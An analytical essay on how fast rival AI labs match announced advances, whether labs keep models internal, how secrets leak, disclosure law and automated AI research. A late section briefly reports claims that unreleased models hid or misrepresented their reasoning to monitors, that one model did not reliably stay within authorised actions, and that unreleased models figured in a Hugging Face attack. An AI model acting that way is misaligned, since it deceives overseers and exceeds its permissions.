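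AlphaEvolve made headlines by finding a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with complex entries using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7, or 49.

Google announced AlphaEvolve but kept the code. About a week later, the engineer Asankhaya Sharma published OpenEvolve, an open version built from Google's description, which calls whatever language model the user pays for. Sharma tested it on one of the problems in the AlphaEvolve paper, fitting 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. OpenEvolve reached 2.634, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635. That autumn, the Tokyo company Sakana AI released another version that needed far fewer attempts on the same problem.

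This is the shortest lag in the table for anyone who actually started after the announcement. It was short because the expensive ingredient, a capable language model, was for sale, and DeepMind had published the system's ancestor, FunSearch, in 2023. Copiers only had to write some software, and they had a good description of it.

Matching AlphaEvolve on circle packing doesn't show that a system could match its results inside Google, where engineers used it on chip designs and the code that trains Gemini. Outsiders can't repeat those runs. Google also said that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve had found for its data centres had been running for more than a year. During that year, academic groups published smaller related systems, mostly for narrower tasks, without knowing what Google had. The open version appeared a week after the paper, which came out at least a year after Google first used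 the system.

### AlphaFold 2

Protein researchers went through something similar before language models mattered much. Every two years the organisers of a contest called CASP hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and teams predict the shapes. The usual score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of the protein's building blocks that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right position, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. In the contest that closed at the start of December 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, which is roughly the accuracy of laboratory methods. No other team came near it.

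DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 in a talk and a short abstract and promised a full paper, which did not appear until July 2021. In the meantime, Minkyung Baek, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold. They wrote that they had explored designs using ideas related to those DeepMind had presented. Their network processes a protein's sequence, the distances between its parts, and its coordinates in space at the same time, passing information among the three. They posted a preprint in mid-June 2021 and described the network's accuracy as approaching that of AlphaFold 2.

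Baker's group had been predicting protein structures for over twenty years, was among the best of the other entrants in 2020, and already had data, software and a working neural network. Even with these advantages and the outline from DeepMind's talk, it took six and a half months to come close to AlphaFold 2, and it did not match it. The two groups' papers came out on the same day in July 2021, and DeepMind published its code with its paper. After that there was little reason to keep trying to match AlphaFold 2 independently, so nobody knows how long it would have taken from the talk alone. A separate academic project, OpenFold, reproduced AlphaFold 2 in 2022, including code for training it, but it had the published paper to work from.

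Of the cases here, AlphaFold comes closest to a clean test of how much an outline helps others reproduce a result. But it involved a different field, small academic teams, and far less money than the AI companies now spend.

### The Navier–Stokes rumour

In this case, nobody announced anything at first. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize problems. One is whether a flow that starts smoothly under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Euler equations leave out viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, and are somewhat easier to handle.

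According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard on Tuesday 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. It had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and the model was doing unusually well. OpenAI assigned groups of agents (copies of the model that can use tools to work on a task) to all the open problems. After one group of nearly 100 agents settled a version of the Euler question in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved its resources to Navier–Stokes. A group with around 10,000 agents running at once had a proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship public model, then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

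Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Altman explained, "we were curious if ours could do it too". Executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

The rumour was wrong. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had resolved the Euler question for a fluid pushed by an outside force. That result is important but does not solve a Millennium problem. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. The company had spent millions of dollars mistakenly believing that somebody else had succeeded.

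OpenAI's description of September fits Greenblatt's point about motivation. The rumour gave OpenAI a reason to try then, and it already had the capability, which was four days old and still improving. Of the four parts of a copying lag, learning of the supposed advance and deciding to pursue it happened on the same day, finding the argument took 88 hours, and building a model was unnecessary. But OpenAI also says that the model's sudden improvement prompted the attempt, so it would probably have tried these problems soon even without the rumour.

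Buckmaster gives a different account. According to Scientific American, he says that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and turned to forcing, a part of the official problem that most people ignored, after hearing of his work. If so, the rumour included part of the method as well as news of success. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means. OpenAI says that it gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the question, two of which allow a force, and that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work. It admits it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

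Each side is defending its claim to credit, and outsiders can't check the central question. Quanta Magazine reports that both efforts relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. OpenAI's agents could also read a stored copy of the web. This weakens the idea that forcing had to come from a leak.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. That was 73 days after OpenAI published, but this follow-up is no easier to use as evidence because the pair had been working on the subject all along and could by then read OpenAI's proof.

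### Results from models nobody else can use

On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger batch of mathematics from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the total as 722 papers in 372 groups, while other reports give 706 results or 377 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the contents of the release.

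OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published results for 372. It claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solutions to special cases for another 27%. By this count, the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it was given. About 42% of the 372 come with a complete Lean certificate. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the statements in those certificates matched the original problems, and OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14.

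A rival reading this release in October got the finished arguments and learned that an ordinary amount of computing was enough to produce them. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly $100 to $1,000 for each result, compared with millions for Navier–Stokes. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so the rival learned little about how OpenAI had prompted the model. The release does not describe how OpenAI trained it.

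The next result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. An AI system had already proved a weaker version, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had figured out how that proof works. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean.

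The confirmation is unusually strong for such a new result. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is valid and that it proves exactly the standard statement. Dozens of people had compiled the files, and several independently written checkers had accepted an exported copy. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors in any of the 175,187 files. The proof also covers the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, called Dirichlet L-functions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) noted on 22 November that the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

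It is less certain that this case involved a withheld model. Știrile ProTV's *Ipoteza Riemann, rezolvată?*, drawing on the AFP news agency, reports that Alpöge did not say which version of Claude he had used, but Huxiu's *AI"奥本海默"时刻* (2026) reports that he wrote of using an undisclosed version. Anthropic has not settled the question. An unreleased model is plausible, since Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) had reported in September that an unreleased research version of Claude had improved on old results about the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also steered the work, so the proof does not show what the model can do alone.

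No other company had shown a comparable result by late November, and it is hard to see how one could. Once a proof is public, a second system can read it, so reproducing it demonstrates very little. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, some 220 times shorter than the original. A rival could now shorten the proof in the same way even if it could not have found it. To show that it had caught up, it would need to solve a different problem of similar difficulty, and there is no agreed way to identify such problems.

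Here too, someone else nearly made the discovery independently. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI and had shown the argument to other mathematicians months earlier. People using AI then found possible gaps in the draft, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem*.

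### Why the short lags may mislead

Laboratories choose what to announce and when. If a company expects a rival to match an advance within weeks, it gives up little by announcing it and may want the credit first. It has more to lose if it expects to be alone for two years. Suppose a laboratory has ten advances, of which rivals would match five in a month and five in 24 months, and it announces only the first five. The average lag among the announced cases would be 1 month, while the true average is 12.5 months. AlphaEvolve, which Google used internally for a year without announcing it, is the table's only example of an advance held back, and we know about it because Google chose to disclose it.

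The table also leaves out announced results that nobody has matched, because a lag exists only once somebody has caught up.

A rival can match a score without copying the method. RoseTTAFold had a different network from AlphaFold 2, and nobody can compare DeepSeekMath-V2's training with OpenAI's because OpenAI has not published its own. This may not matter much for how long a lead lasts, since a rival that reaches the same ability by another method has still ended the lead. But systems with the same score can differ greatly in cost or in the range of problems they can solve. For example, OpenEvolve packed circles as well as AlphaEvolve did, which is little evidence that it would be as useful for designing chips.

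No follower in these cases started from nothing. OpenAI had a finished base model when Mythos appeared and a better one when the Navier–Stokes rumour reached it, Baker's group had decades of work behind it, and Sharma could pay to use an existing model for the hard part. The cases are good evidence that news of a result, even false news, can make a prepared organisation move within days. None of them shows an organisation building a capability after hearing only that it was possible, with no earlier work in the area and no model to buy. The nearest example is DeepSeek's work after the olympiad, but that took about four months, and DeepSeek had been working on learned judges since at least the spring.

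## Would a laboratory keep its best advances internal, and could it hide them?

Every follower in those cases had heard something, even if only a rumour. A laboratory that wanted its rivals to hear nothing would have to give up the sales and credit that a release brings, and prevent its staff, the press and regulators from revealing the advance.

### Reasons to hold a model back

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, set out the strategic argument for withholding advances in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). Stix and colleagues observe that researchers are the scarcest and most valuable staff an AI company has. A model that could do much of their work might earn the company more in its own laboratory than on sale. Selling the model would also give competitors the same help. A company in the lead may therefore stop selling its best models,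 and stop publishing about them, until its rivals have no chance of catching up.

*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on its competitor Anthropic's Claude. If Anthropic kept its strongest model internal, Meta's engineers would have to use a weaker one.

The weakest part of the Apollo argument is the claim by Stix and colleagues that the field has a "winner takes all" dynamic. They take the phrase from the International AI Safety Report, where it describes competition for customers. Training a model is expensive (about $40 million for GPT-4) but answering a question costs a few cents, so the leading company can serve a huge market cheaply and crowd out the others. This advantage exists only if the leader sells its model. The case for withholding a model therefore depends on how much research it can do, and in early 2025 the evidence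 on that was mostly forecasts by company executives.

Stix and colleagues also list models that companies kept internal for a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished its speech system Voice Engine more than a year before making it public. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases show that long delays are normal, but they are poor evidence that companies were trying to deny rivals access. OpenAI, for example, said it spent GPT-4's six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement.

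By September 2026 there was more direct testimony from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. He wrote that GPT-6 Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage "while it wasn't generally available". According to his post, which Liberty quotes, productivity rose so much that the team brought some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was promoting a model that OpenAI had just begun to sell, and he gave no measurements. His example is also about shipping products sooner, not finding better ways to train models. OpenAI then gave up the advantage, having decided that Astra was worth more on the market than as a private tool.

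A company may also hold a model back because it fears that people will misuse it or lose control of it. This affects rivals differently, because a company that withholds a model for safety has little reason to conceal it and may want to publicise it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If the aim is to stay ahead, the company gains most by saying nothing. But a company can have both motives, and would be more comfortable citing safety in public.

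### Reasons to release

The leading laboratories need a lot of money. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the filing that the company has about $131 billion on hand and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. The cash would cover about a sixth of that. Customers and new investors have to supply the rest, and investors want to see growing sales.

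The filing also contains an argument for internal use. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Its shareholders are therefore paying for both model sales and the use of models in research, which compete for the same chips.

Competition pushes companies to release an advance when rivals have something similar to sell, because holding it back loses customers and denies those rivals very little. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, quotes Amodei, who wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and by doing so had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

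Sottiaux described the months before general release as an advantage, but he was talking about how fast his own team could work, while Amodei was talking about a lead over other companies' products. A company that delays a release can lose ground to those products while its own team works faster. Both men also had reasons to exaggerate, since Sottiaux was praising a product and Amodei was defending his company's record on safety.

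The effect of secrecy on recruitment is harder to assess. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to seem a good cultural fit. Amodei's evidence is about safety practices, not models, but it suggests that candidates choose a laboratory by what they can see from outside, which would be little if the laboratory released and published nothing.

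### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. One question was whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research.

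Of the twenty participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six had more mixed views, for example that Meta would behave differently from OpenAI. The participants gave the following reasons, and many mentioned reasons on both sides.

| Reason | Favours | Interviews mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a competitive advantage | Internal use | 12 |
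| Limited computing power | Internal use | 10 |
| Stopping capabilities from spreading | Internal use | 6 |
| Financial pressure | Release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Release | 7 |
| Business model and company culture | Release | 6 |
| Outside customers with specialised uses | Release | 4 |
| Knowledge will spread anyway | Release | 3 |

Chips serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One former employee of a leading laboratory suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research work worth $1 million in salaries. If that ratio were right, the company would gain more by using the computing for research than by selling it for less than ten times its cost. He offered the figures as an illustration and did not calculate them.

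On the other side, a start-up founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because the laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and need to show growing revenue. A researcher at a leading laboratory expected that if a company kept such a model to itself, the US government would step in and the FBI would raid it. Several participants described a middle course, in which a company keeps a large model internal and sells smaller models trained on its outputs. That would bring in revenue and make distillation by rivals less rewarding.

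The study is more useful for these reasons than for its percentages, which are uncertain. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. They recruited some through papers on self-improving AI and others through recommendations from earlier participants, so people who take the subject seriously are probably overrepresented. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, the true share expecting internal use could have been anywhere from about 27% to 73%. One researcher devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the participants' positions into them. The abstract also gives a different figure, with 17 of 25 participants expecting advanced research models to be increasingly reserved for internal use. That question was perhaps looser, but the paper does not explain the difference.

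### How things stood in late 2026

A year after the interviews, OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back models, and both gave safety as the reason. At the end of September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

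On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in Axios (*AI employees sound alarm*) that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Some sources said that the models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. According to the report, staff were debating whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

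The sources were anonymous, and alarmed employees are more likely than contented ones to call a journalist. The report also describes a debate rather than a decision. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, one option under discussion was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell access through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would then get the model's answers only within a narrow range of tasks. This would protect revenue better than withholding the models completely, and rivals would have less to study than they had with o1.

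An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which weakens the safety argument for keeping models internal. Doing so prevents misuse by customers, but if a model deceives the people supervising it, the engineers who use it every day are exposed first.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar saying that the public deserved to hear directly from these employees, and Senator Brian Schatz calling it indefensible to delay action until the next year. On 30 November Amodei published his second essay on slowing down. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed within hours with an essay calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

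Anthropic also announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, put off the general release of some models until it could detect misuse better. Smaller internal research would continue. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. So Anthropic has limited internal use as well as release, though only briefly and with an exemption for safety work.

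Outsiders cannot check much of this. As techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. The blog also notes that the company's share filing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, which makes the delay more believable because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

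Investors do not seem to have punished the company. The Business Times reports that the shares rose more than 10% on 30 November, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay. Postponing a training run also has no effect on the current quarter's sales, so it tested investors' patience only mildly.

In each of these cases, the company announced that it was holding a model back, or the press found out within weeks. None yet matches the scenario Stix and colleagues had in mind, in which a company conceals its best model to stay ahead.

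### Staff moves and conversation

A laboratory can hide that an advance exists, how good it is, or how it works. Each kind of leak reveals a different amount.

Mansfield (1985), in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, surveyed a random sample of 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries. Firms reported that rivals learned of a decision to develop a major new product or process about 12 to 18 months after it was made, on average. Development often took three years or more, so rivals commonly heard of a project before it was half finished. Details of how a new product or process worked generally reached rivals within about a year of its development, though processes leaked more slowly than products.

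He described information spreading when employees changed jobs, when engineers at different firms talked informally and at conferences, and through suppliers and customers. These routes are familiar in AI. The firms could not directly observe what rivals knew, so they reported their impressions. A rival that knew about a project also could not necessarily copy it.

Information probably spreads through staff more easily in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Amodei's remarks about recruits imply that the same people interview at several laboratories. Former employees are not allowed to take documents, but they will remember which experiments failed. One engineer could have told another the main lesson of o1, that a simple method was enough,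 in a short conversation.

But such conversations produced no rival model before o1's release. They probably spread news of an advance widely, but spread its method only to the few people who talk to somebody who worked on it.

Some leaks are deliberate. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes the company's warnings about government-backed hackers, people who take jobs under false identities, and employees pressured by outsiders to share data. Stolen weights would reveal more than any conversation, because the thief could run the model. Anthropic cited protection against such theft as a reason for delaying its next training run. According to Business Today, the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that a laboratory's secrets depend on many small details.

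Employees may also go public out of concern about safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about safety researchers OpenAI had fired and asked him to protect whistleblowers. Such a whistleblower has reason to reveal that a model exists and what it can do, but little reason to explain how the company trained it.

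### The press, and models that attract attention

Reporters have found out about several unreleased systems, and they have usually learned that a system existed and something of what it could do.

| System or result | How it came out | Existence | Capability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Q* and Strawberry, 2023–24 | Staff and an internal document | Yes | Vaguely | No |
| Google's AlphaEvolve, in use for more than a year | Google's own announcement | Hidden until then | Hidden until then | Hidden until then |
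| Anthropic's Mythos, March 2026 | Draft announcement exposed | Yes | Yes, in the company's words | No |
| Work on Euler equations, September 2026 | Rumour among laboratories | Yes | Exaggerated | Disputed |
| Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2026 | More than two dozen sources | Yes | In general terms | No |

Mythos gives a rough idea of how quickly a secret can get out. By Amodei's dates, Anthropic had the model in February, and the drafts became public in late March. The company therefore kept the model's existence secret for one to two months, compared with the 12 to 18 months in Mansfield's survey. But Anthropic was already preparing to announce Mythos, and a company that planned no announcement would have no such drafts that could become public.

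The press can also expose a result before its announcement. On 30 November, The Business Times carried a Reuters report, based on three sources, that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. There was already speculation that AI models had made mathematical discoveries that could weaken some encryption. A rival reading the report would know which field to look at but not what Anthropic had found.

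Using an unreleased model can also reveal that it exists. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst security incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. A company cannot hide a model's existence once the model has broken into someone else's computers. If a laboratory starts shipping products six months ahead of its plans, as Sottiaux described, competitors will also wonder why, although they may attribute the speed to better management or more chips.

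The table gives too gloomy a picture of secrecy, because a secret that nobody has uncovered cannot appear in it.

### What the law makes companies disclose

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main rules on advanced AI as they stood in January 2026. California and New York laws explicitly mention internal use, and the EU's rules appear to cover it in part.

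California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from their internal use of models. Every quarter, they send the state a confidential summary of these assessments without the underlying test data, and the state has no independent way to verify it. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns. The law's requirements depend partly on whether a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but the law does not define the word.

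New York's RAISE Act requires similar quarterly summaries and leaves the same word undefined. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to register, but Kwon and Casper found no protection for whistleblowers in it. The register lists the companies but not their internal systems. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

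The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but the line between research and other use is unclear when the same model also writes a company's production code. The Act's Code of Practice requires a detailed report on a model when the developer places it on the market. For a model that stays internal, the main document is a general description of the company's safety procedures. Developers must report serious incidents for both kinds of model.

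| Rule | What the authority learns about a model that stays internal | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably that it exists, and its catastrophic risks in summary | Nothing directly |
| RAISE Act | The same, from 2027 | Who has registered, if the state publishes the list |
| EU rules | Safety procedures, and serious incidents | Whatever the company publishes |

None of the three requires a company to explain its training method to competitors, so a laboratory could comply with all of them and keep an advance in training secret. Regulators would get some idea of the dangers, which depend on capability, but a summary of catastrophic risks might leave out an improvement that only speeds up research. Kwon and Casper's broader complaint is that regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, so they must ask, and need to know what to ask about.

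Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want companies to reveal more, including test scores for internal models and the share of computing they use. They accept that rivals could then learn of a new pretraining run long before release, or see that a company had moved its computing towards internal research and feel obliged to do the same. The second risk is the same mechanism as with o1, except that rivals would be reacting to a computing figure instead of a benchmark score. They therefore suggest brief public summaries, published after a short delay, with the details going to regulators and auditors under confidentiality agreements.

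Under the EU's Code, when a company puts a model on the market, its report must describe how the company has used the model in development. The authorities would therefore learn about a long period of internal use only after it had ended.

Two other kinds of disclosure may prove just as revealing. Companies that sell shares must tell investors about important risks, and Anthropic's filing mentioned its training delay a month before Amodei's essay did. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They must keep what they learn confidential, but they add to the number of people who know about the company's internal work.

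### Products and processes

Manufacturers' long-standing distinction between products and processes applies well to AI advances. A competitor can buy a product and take it apart, while a process, such as a way of making steel, stays in the factory.

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of nearly 1,500 research laboratories in American manufacturing. Managers estimated the share of their recent innovations for which each means of protection had worked. The averages were as follows.

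| Means of protection | Product innovations | Process innovations |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Being first | 53% | 38% |
| Complementary manufacturing | 46% | 43% |
| Complementary sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Secrecy protected products and processes equally often. For products, being first to market worked about as often as secrecy, but for processes every other method worked clearly less often. Secrecy can protect a product only until the firm sells it, so managers may have had the period before launch in mind. A process can stay hidden for years after the goods it makes go on sale.

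o1 was a product with a secret process behind it. A model that a laboratory uses only to improve its other models is itself part of a process, because customers get nothing from it except better products. Google's unannounced year with AlphaEvolve fits this pattern. On this evidence, an advance that speeds up research is easier to hide than one that a company sells, and a company would have less reason to reveal it.

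The comparison with manufacturers is imperfect because AI secrets are probably harder to keep but more valuable. AI researchers publish more, change jobs more and talk on public forums, and journalists follow their companies closely, so news of a project probably travels faster than it did among manufacturers in 1985. A thief can also copy a model's weights onto a drive, which is impossible with a steelworks. But AI advances quickly, so even a short period of secrecy matters more. A delay of 12 to 18 months would leave a chemical company's rivals behind on one product, while an AI laboratory that kept a method secret for that long could train several generations of models with it.

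## What changes when the advance comes from automated research?

In automated AI research, AI systems do research and engineering that improves later AI systems. If a laboratory's agents find a cheaper way to train models, the laboratory can hide that process more easily than it could hide a product, and the discovery may help the agents make the next one. Rivals would then have less to copy and less time to copy it. But they would have research agents too, and might buy some of them from the leader.

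### How much research is automated now

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development. The evidence has to come from inside the companies, so nearly all of it is self-reported.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at public prices.

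Those numbers measure activity. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a day to the total. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

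Anthropic published its own index that month, using its own models to make the ratings. They rated Claude as having "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February, though it still worked under human supervision. If that 26% were a share of working time, and Claude finished its part instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the remaining work, so the real effect may be larger, but Anthropic has reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration.

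When one step speeds up, the next slowest step becomes the bottleneck, a pattern engineers call Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Faster research should eventually produce models that improve faster than the old trend. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found conflicting evidence of this. Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trendline, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. Anthropic has an interest in its own result, but Epoch AI would miss an acceleration that had so far improved only unreleased models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes more informative measures, such as how research spending is divided between people and capital and how researchers spend their time.

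### Does each gain make the next one easier?

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a "recursive gain" positive if an AI system contributes to a successor that needs less effort to achieve the next advance of similar size. One such gain gives a laboratory a lead, and a long run of them might keep that lead growing.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when that would happen. They track algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory needs half as much computing to train a model of given ability. Greater efficiency produces better models, and better models help to raise efficiency again. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if capabilities speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. That requires

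(return to research) × *r* × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the percentage growth in efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because efficiency and effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. A model gains 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, each time training becomes about 2.7 times larger or more efficient. The extra research effort that one more index point is worth, *r*, is unknown. The threshold for *r* is 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

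The paper's rough estimate of *r* is 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A 9% increase for each point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points, while a 15% increase would compound to about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but seems to be strengthening.

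I would put little weight on the exact gap between 9% and 15%.

The fourfold figure is self-reported and very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and it comes from users of Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The threshold is also uncertain, because the tripling of efficiency is a 2024 estimate for pretraining alone, and the paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole development process. Putting tenfold into the formula and leaving effort unchanged gives a return of about 2.1 and a threshold of about 7%, which 9% would exceed. Research effort has probably also grown faster, which would push the threshold back up.

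The threshold determines whether the gap between two laboratories can narrow without copying. If they have equal staff and chips and learn nothing from each other, the outcome depends on which side of the threshold they are on. Above it, efficiency grows faster the higher it already is, so the leader pulls away. Below it, the laboratory that is behind grows faster, and the gap narrows. The assumption of equal inputs favors the laboratory that is behind, since a leader with better products can usually afford more chips.

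An acceleration may also be temporary, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two necessary steps that cost 50 each, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total from 100 to 55, but making it ten times cheaper again cuts the total only to 50.5. A follower that had made only the first improvement would be almost level with the leader.

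The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on these questions in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes four patterns that participants had in mind. The last column of the table is an inference about followers that does not appear in the workshop report.

| Pattern | What happens | What it would mean for a follower |
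|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Agents do more and more of the work, and faster progress soon removes each obstacle | A short head start could become a very large one |
| Fizzle | Agents do more of the work, but further gains need too much computing and capabilities level off | It reaches the same plateau later |
| Amdahl's law | Agents speed up some tasks, and the rest set the pace | The lead depends on people and hardware |
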